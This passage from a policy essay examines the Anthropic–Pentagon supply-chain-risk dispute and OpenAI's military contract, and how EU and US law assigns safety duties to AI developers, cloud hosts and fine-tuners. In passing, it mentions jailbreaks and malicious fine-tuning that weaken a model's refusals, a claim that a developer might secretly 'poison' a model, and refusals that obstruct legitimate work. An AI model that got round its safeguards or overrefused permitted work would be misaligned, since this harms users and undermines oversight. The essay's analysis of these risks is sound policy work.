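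Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. The Pentagon completed the paperwork on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table shows the main differences.

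| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (the 2018 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |
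| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked by a final order | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it largely abandoned that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin saw no evidence for this and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

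In April, the D.C. Circuit had already declined to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage the military's AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". In September, the majority held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no "kill switch", but reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber".

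That reasoning has some force, because a customer that needs the latest model depends on its developer and can't fully inspect what the training did. But this is true of every developer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the Act covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

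On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

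### What the label meant for hosts and contractors

Hegseth's post of February 27 went much further than either law. It barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the post would have forced Amazon, which supplies cloud services to the government, to choose between its military contracts and Anthropic. If it kept the contracts, it could not have sold Claude even to a civilian customer such as an insurer. Any other host with military contracts would have faced the same choice.

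The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this part of the order. Judge Lin still treated it as a real threat, because the Pentagon can quietly deny future contracts to companies that displease it. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers asked what the measures meant for them. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

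The narrower designation still in force restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Hosts can still sell Claude to other customers.

A manufacturer might use Claude through Bedrock for its payroll, for a civilian airline's orders and for a Pentagon design contract. Only the third use is clearly covered, but the manufacturer has to keep the three separate itself because AWS usually can't tell which contract a request serves. The manufacturer may find it cheaper to drop Claude. Lawyers at Blank Rome, cited in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advise contractors to consider dropping it.

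The D.C. Circuit accepted this breadth. It held that the Secretary could make a "clean break" and did not have to examine each contractor's uses of Claude, which shifts that work from the Pentagon to the contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. A host that negotiates its own limits on military use has the same reason to worry, since the majority's reading applies to "any person" who can restrict a product.

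### OpenAI's agreement

On February 27, the day of Hegseth's order, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply the Pentagon with models for classified systems. OpenAI's account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), quotes parts of the contract, but the full contract is not public.

Under its deal with the Defense Department, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not for "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. OpenAI doesn't name the cloud provider. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses, though its agreement with Microsoft already let it serve national security customers through other clouds.

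OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers itself, which it says lets it verify independently that the military respects the limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". It is unclear whether this means they can read prompts, stop a request or only give advice.

OpenAI lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract's wording is looser. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

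OpenAI replies that the contract fixes today's laws and policies as the standard, even if the government changes them later. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives the date of the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing before deployment, but the clause on human control has no date. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. This argument is persuasive for a drone that loses its connection, but less so for a weapon that stays in contact with a data centre.

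The terms on surveillance are firmer, because OpenAI and the Pentagon added to them on March 2. The new text prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data the government buys. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

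OpenAI criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. This criticism fits Claude Gov, where Anthropic banned two uses unconditionally but could not check whether anyone obeyed the bans. OpenAI accepted weaker wording on weapons but kept far more control over the service. If its safeguards work as described, OpenAI is more likely than Anthropic to discover uses that its contract prohibits.

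The Pentagon's acceptance of these terms is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. It had objected that Anthropic might alter Claude's behaviour, yet it agreed to let OpenAI update classifiers on a working military system. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a developer that can block requests today seems closer to "denying" a product's function than one that can only train the next version. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

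### Three kinds of limit

Suppose an intelligence office wants to use a model to build files on thousands of American protesters. A contract can forbid this, training can make the model refuse, or a classifier can block the requests. The table shows how each kind of limit can fail and whether the developer would find out.

| Limit | Who can remove it | Would the developer know? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in a contract | The parties, by agreement; in practice the user can ignore it | It would know of an amendment to its own contract, but might never learn of a violation on a classified system |
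| Refusal trained into the model | The developer, by training a new version; anyone able to fine-tune the weights; a user, for one conversation, with a jailbreak | Only if it made the change itself or can see the traffic |
| Technical control that the developer operates | The developer; the customer can avoid it by using another model | Yes, if someone switches it off; no, if a request gets past it unnoticed |

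A contractual ban is the easiest restriction to write but the hardest to check. Claude Gov had one, but Anthropic would have learned of a violation only if Palantir, a government employee or a journalist reported it. Such a ban still has some value, because officials who know about it may obey it and lawyers can cite it after a violation.

A trained refusal works without human monitoring, even inside a sealed military network, but only if the model detects the prohibited use. The office's request for a summary of one person's public posts would look like thousands of innocent requests. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work, as the public health agency found. They worry a military customer more than a contractual ban does, because the customer can read a contract but has to discover refusals by testing. The government's later arguments in California reflect this worry, as it feared that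 Anthropic would build its "moral and policy judgments" into Claude whatever the contract allowed.

The developer could run a classifier to detect thousands of similar summaries if someone stores the requests, as commercial clouds do for abuse monitoring. The military would then have to let the developer monitor some of its classified work and accept that a false alarm could block an urgent request.

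No single limit would be enough in the case of the protesters' files. The contract has to define the forbidden use, since a classifier can't determine what counts as mass surveillance, and someone outside the office has to see enough traffic to notice it. If the developer can't see any traffic, the host or an independent inspector with a security clearance could monitor it. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms assign this role to the host.

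### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's case rests on accountability, since voters can replace a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar point in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

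Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but if a ban allows exceptions, someone has to grant them.

Developers answer that they are responsible for what they sell and know better than the customer how it fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's "understanding of how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing its military expertise. This is a good argument about autonomous weapons. A manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose should say so, and an order from an elected official doesn't make it more reliable. The argument also implies that Anthropic should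 lift the ban if testing shows that a later model is reliable enough.

The argument is weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic objected mainly that the law is out of date. Elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide what the law should permit. Anthropic can still refuse to take part, as other suppliers refuse work they object to, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The government could have ended the dispute in February by switching suppliers, with Anthropic's help.

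A "lawful use" standard also gives the Pentagon more discretion than the appeal to elected authority suggests, because the rules on human control of weapons come partly from the department's own policy, which the Secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. If Congress wrote both limits into law, or expressly rejected them, the military would have the same rules whichever developer it used, and a supplier would not have to risk its business to keep the limits in a contract.

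## What laws and proposals require of hosts and modifiers

Legislatures have begun to regulate frontier models, but they place most duties on the company that trained the model. The rules largely don't cover hosts that only run a model or customers that fine-tune one. The European Union's AI Act addresses both cases in the most detail.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes an AI model, such as Claude, from an AI system, a finished product built on a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *provider* as anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark. A *deployer* uses a system for professional purposes. A *downstream provider* builds a model into a system, whether or not it trained the model.

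Suppose the chemistry tutor from the earlier example runs on Claude through Bedrock. Anthropic is the model's provider, the tutoring company is the downstream provider, and a school that uses the tutor in lessons is a deployer. AWS runs the model but doesn't clearly fit any of these definitions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the role of *downstream modifier*, a company other than the original provider that changes a model, for example by fine-tuning it.

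The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model for regulators, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and give information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

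The tutoring company would therefore receive some information about Claude. The minimum, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, includes the model's intended tasks, usage policy, size, licence and the origin of its training data. It doesn't include how often jailbreaks succeed or which classifiers the developer runs on its own service. Article 53 also requires enough information for a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", which a regulator could reasonably interpret as covering a known weakness. But this information is for companies that build systems, so a host that only runs the model has no clear right to it. The article also doesn't require anyone to report back to the developer, for example when a jailbreak has worked.

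### A host that changes nothing

A host that runs another company's model unchanged almost certainly has no duties as its provider. AWS didn't develop Claude or have it developed, and it sells the model under Anthropic's name. The European Commission's guidelines include a similar example, in which a developer that uploads its model to an online repository hosted by another company remains the provider. Bedrock does more than a repository, because AWS runs the model and charges for its answers. But under the guidelines, the developer is also the provider whenever it first supplies its model to another company in the EU.

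The Act also has duties for importers and distributors, but it defines both by the AI systems they sell, so a company that resells a model has no equivalent role. Owning part of a developer doesn't make a company a provider either, so Amazon and Google have no duties under these rules as Anthropic's investors. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they aren't binding and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

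The guidelines make an exception when a developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution. In that case, whoever builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU counts as the model's provider. If a host offered such a model in the EU anyway, the provider's duties could fall on a customer such as the tutoring company, which knows far less about the model than the host does.

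A host may have a narrower duty when a customer builds a "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for pricing life insurance. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an insurer that builds such software must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model or service for it, specifying the information, technical access and other help the insurer needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could entitle the insurer to information that AWS's standard terms don't provide. But its purpose is to make the insurer's product compliant, and it wouldn't oblige AWS to look for people misusing Claude. The requirement will also take longer to have any effect, because amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

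A separate EU directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. These duties could apply if someone broke into a data centre's systems and stole model weights, but they do little to stop a paying customer from asking a model for help with a pathogen.

The July amendments also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, solely responsible for supervising a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Google's Gemini app is one example. When Microsoft builds a product on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model, but a national authority will often supervise the product. Each regulator, like each company, may then see only part of what went wrong.

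### How the Code of Practice treats other companies' clouds

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not DeepSeek. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed as providers of their own models, so their signatures don't commit them to anything for the Claude and GPT models they host.

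The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, mentions hosts only indirectly. Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees, modifiers and downstream providers, and accept that this may involve agreements to share information. Several of the measures would be hard for a developer to carry out without such an agreement:

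- Safeguards must suit the way the developer distributes the model and must withstand jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning.
- The developer must keep a register of every device and location where it stores the weights of a model that isn't available for download, and must restrict physical access to the data centres.
- The developer may proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable, including the risks from its use by others. If they aren't, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

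The last of these measures matters most for the hosts. Anthropic's public documents don't show whether it can force AWS to take Claude down. If it can't, it may be unable to keep the promise it made when it signed the Code. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to demand the right to a takedown in its contracts. It also has a good argument for that right, since AWS's parent company has accepted the same measure for its own models.

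The Code also partly replaces the clause on partners' environments that Anthropic removed from its scaling policy. A developer must give the AI Office a report on each model that describes the versions on the market and any differences in their safeguards. The Code counts versions with different safety measures as versions of the same model. If AWS ran weaker classifiers on Claude than Anthropic does, Anthropic would arguably have to report the difference. The public might not find out, because signatories publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

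The Code's measures on monitoring and incidents are weaker. A developer must monitor its model in its own products. For other companies' products, the Code lists methods to consider, such as analysing usage data in ways that protect privacy or collecting reports of broken usage rules. A developer must tell third parties how to report serious incidents to it, but the Code doesn't require the host to report them.

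If an attacker used Claude on Bedrock to shut down a power station, Anthropic would have two days to report the incident to the AI Office after learning that Claude was involved. If AWS took three weeks to tell Anthropic, the report would be delayed by three weeks without either company breaking the Code. The deadline is strict for a developer that runs its own service, but on a host's service it depends on how quickly the host tells the developer what it knows.

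### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission says this happens when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical indicator is whether the change takes more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is therefore 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes this model with 10²¹ operations uses one ten-thousandth of that amount. A different threshold applies if the modifier doesn't know how much computing the developer used and can't estimate it. This may often be the case, because many developers keep the figure secret. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose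 models. The table applies these rules to the same model.

| Computing used for the change | Share of the original training | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ operations | 0.003% | No |
| 5 × 10²⁴ operations | 17% | Yes, but only if it can't learn or estimate the original figure |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations | 40% | Yes |

The middle row is odd because two companies could make the same change to the same model, and only the less informed one would have a provider's duties. Few companies will be in this position, since hardly any spend that much changing another company's model.

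Even an ambitious change to a model can fall far below the one-third threshold. Microsoft's retraining of DeepSeek's R1 changed how the model handled both Chinese politics and dangerous requests, yet by this measure Microsoft would not have become the provider. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active weight per token of training text. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion weights active at a time. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Microsoft used about 460,000 examples. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1/2,000 of the threshold.

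The rule can miss such changes because it measures the amount of training and ignores its content. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. A modifier usually keeps the same number of weights, so the rule in effect compares the amount of new data with the old. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat modifiers of small and large models equally. But a model's safety doesn't change in proportion to the amount of new data, and training on the insurer's harmless claims letters could weaken its refusals while staying far below the threshold.

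The Commission could still decide that a much smaller change had significantly altered a model's systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion". But its *General FAQ* makes this seem unlikely, since it says that businesses become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed a third of the original computing.

The rule has a reasonable defence. Thousands of businesses fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and few of them could carry out the duties of a frontier developer. The Commission also reasons that the original provider can't foresee the risks of a very large modification, which implies that it can foresee those of small ones and should prepare for them. The Code's measure on malicious fine-tuning follows the same logic. However, the original provider can prepare only for modifications in general. On Bedrock, Anthropic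 can't examine a customer's finished copy, so under these rules nobody has a provider's duty to test the version that the customer's users will receive.

It is also unclear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a model through a host. Under the guidelines, the answer depends on the case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. On Bedrock, the customer supplies the training examples, but AWS holds the weights and runs the training, so AWS may be more likely to count as the modifier. For now the answer rarely matters, because such jobs are far too small to make anyone a provider. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and calls the rule forward-looking.

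A modifier that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier would also have to notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties for the modified model. These duties would suit a host that had retrained a frontier model extensively, since it would have the weights, the computing power and probably the engineers to test the result.

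### California and New York

American state laws are also written for developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger to life, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

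Amazon, Google and Microsoft have these duties only for models they train themselves. If AWS discovered a serious incident involving Claude on Bedrock, SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone, and Anthropic's 15-day reporting deadline would not start until Anthropic found out. The EU's Code has the same weakness, although California's deadline is written into law.

SB 53 is even less likely than the EU's rule to cover a modifier. California's law counts the computing a developer uses for fine-tuning towards the total, but it covers a company only if that company itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the EU example, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would not be a frontier model in California.

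New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it applies to large developers and creates no general safety duty for a cloud company that only hosts a model. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Both laws face opposition in Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reported that a bipartisan draft bill released around the beginning of June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The state laws impose few duties on hosts, so replacing them with a federal law that adds no duties for hosts would change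 little for them.

### Customer checks for cloud companies

Lawmakers have come closer to regulating hosts by proposing that cloud companies know who rents their computers, much as "know your customer" rules require of banks. California's SB 1047, a more ambitious bill than SB 53, would have applied such requirements to any company operating a computing cluster with very fast connections between its machines and a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days.

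If a customer used enough of this computing to train one of the large models that the bill covered, the cloud company would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep the records, including the internet addresses the customer used, and give them to the state's attorney general on request
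- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models under its control.

The shutdown requirement would have been the most useful for hosted models, because it covered running them as well as training them. The other checks would have missed most misuse of a hosted model. The smallest such cluster could finish a fine-tuning job of 10²¹ operations in ten seconds, and answering a question put to Claude takes far less computation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, left out the duties for computing clusters.

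In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was based on an order Trump signed in January 2021 and on Biden's AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The department could probably still adopt the identity checks under the 2021 order, but it doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

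Even if the rule had been in force, it might not have covered the customers of a hosted model. It applied to services on which customers can run software of their own choosing, such as rented bare machines. A customer who sends questions to Claude on Bedrock is using software that AWS has already installed. The rule also would not have covered American customers. It would have helped only a little with the export order on Fable 5, which depended more on the nationality of individual users than on that of the companies holding the accounts.

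### The executive order of June 2026

Current federal policy relies on cooperation with developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directs agencies to test models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), agencies also had to design a voluntary framework by August 1. The framework lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

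The order doesn't mention cloud hosts, but it could still affect them. AWS needs a model's weights before launch day to prepare Bedrock. Under the framework, releases to trusted partners should come after the government's period of access, and it is unclear whether giving a host the weights would count as such a release. If it does, a developer that takes part may have to delay sharing weights with its hosts. Otherwise, a host could be setting up a model that the government is still testing.

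The section on frontier models also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval before a model's release. The export order on Fable 5 came ten days later. The two orders don't formally conflict, because the Commerce Department used existing export powers, but developers and hosts learned that a voluntary system gave them little protection from a sudden compulsory order.

The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and hosts can join voluntarily. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These people are the most culpable, but prosecutors will often need a host's records to identify them, and the order doesn't require hosts to keep any.

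### Proposals for direct duties on hosts

Several researchers, and one of the hosts, have argued that cloud companies should have legal duties of their own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed case. It proposes four roles for "compute providers", the companies that rent out the chips on which developers train and run AI. As *securers*, they would protect AI models and the infrastructure that runs them. As *record keepers*, they would hold information about customers and large computing jobs that a government could use. As *verifiers*, they would check customers' claims, for instance that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. As *enforcers*, they would restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules.

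Supervising cloud companies is attractive because there are few large ones and frontier developers can't easily do without them. A government can supervise three or four companies more easily than thousands of their customers. Heim and colleagues cited Biden's AI order as their example of the United States starting to require record keeping, so Trump removed much of the legal foundation they hoped to build on when he revoked it.

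Microsoft's policy blueprint *Governing AI* (2023) had proposed something similar. It supported licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. It also adapted the banks' rules into "KY3C": know your cloud, know your customers and know your content. The developer would know which cloud its model runs on. For sensitive uses, whichever company deals directly with the customer would know who that customer is. The public would be able to recognise AI-generated content. In the insurer's case, Anthropic would be responsible for knowing that its model runs on AWS, and AWS for knowing who the insurer is. This divides responsibility more clearly than current laws do, but AWS could know who the insurer is without knowing what it does with the model.

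*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that AI products increasingly come from chains of companies connected by flows of data, so a harmful result may not come from any one company. Each company can see only a short distance along the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". When a tutoring company uses Anthropic's model through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic can see only as far as AWS, and AWS may know the tutoring company but not its pupils. If a law makes one company responsible for the whole chain, that company will therefore often be unable to see the problem.

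*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable "Artificial Intelligence as a Service"* (Javadi, Cloete, Cobbe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies selling AI through the cloud should watch for patterns of use that suggest abuse. For example, a customer who searches for a very large number of different people with a face-recognition service may be running a surveillance system. AWS and Microsoft now monitor some hosted models in this way, but mostly under their own policies and contracts.

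### Privacy, competence and power

The most obvious objection to these proposals is privacy, since a cloud company that must monitor its customers may have to read their work. Heim and colleagues reply that a compute provider can learn two important facts from information it largely already has: whether a job is training a model or running one, and how much computing it uses. If thousands of connected chips work continuously for two months, the provider can infer without looking at the data that they are probably training something.

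This answer works well for training, but not for the misuse of a hosted model. A request for help with a pathogen uses about as much computing as a request for a recipe, so a host can distinguish them only by examining the text. Automated classifiers reduce the intrusion, and a law could limit storage and human review to the most capable models, as AWS already does for Fable, but it could not remove the conflict. A legal duty would at least let elected representatives decide how much monitoring is justified. That decision now depends on negotiations between AWS, Anthropic and their largest customers.

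Hosts may also lack the expertise to judge what they find. AWS's reviewers probably know less than Anthropic about which of Claude's answers would help someone make a weapon, and a host that fears a fine may block harmless research. These problems are a reason to divide the duty more carefully. The developer could be required to supply classifiers and instructions, and the host could be required to install them by a deadline and report what the classifiers flag. The host would not need expertise in biology for either task. The objection about expertise is also weaker than it was, because Microsoft tested Grok 4 before selling it and Amazon found a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards within two days.

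The objection about power is harder to answer because the large hosts compete with the developers they serve. If a law made them enforcers, Amazon could suspend a rival's model or customer and describe the decision as compliance. Cobbe, Veale and Singh already worry about the influence that a few cloud companies have over AI supply chains. The data centre licences that Microsoft proposed could strengthen the same companies by making it expensive for smaller hosts to enter the market. But if small hosts were exempt, people who want to avoid the rules would move to them, or download a model and run it themselves.

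A legislature could reduce this danger by leaving hosts less to decide. It could specify what they must record and report, let a regulator rather than the host determine whether a developer has broken the rules, and give suspended customers a quick appeal. In an emergency the host would still need to act first, but the law could require it to give the regulator its reasons within a day. The host should also have to apply the same rules to its own models. Heim and colleagues' roles of securer and record keeper fit this approach well because they give a host little power over its competitors. The enforcer role needs the closest supervision because it gives a host the most power over them.
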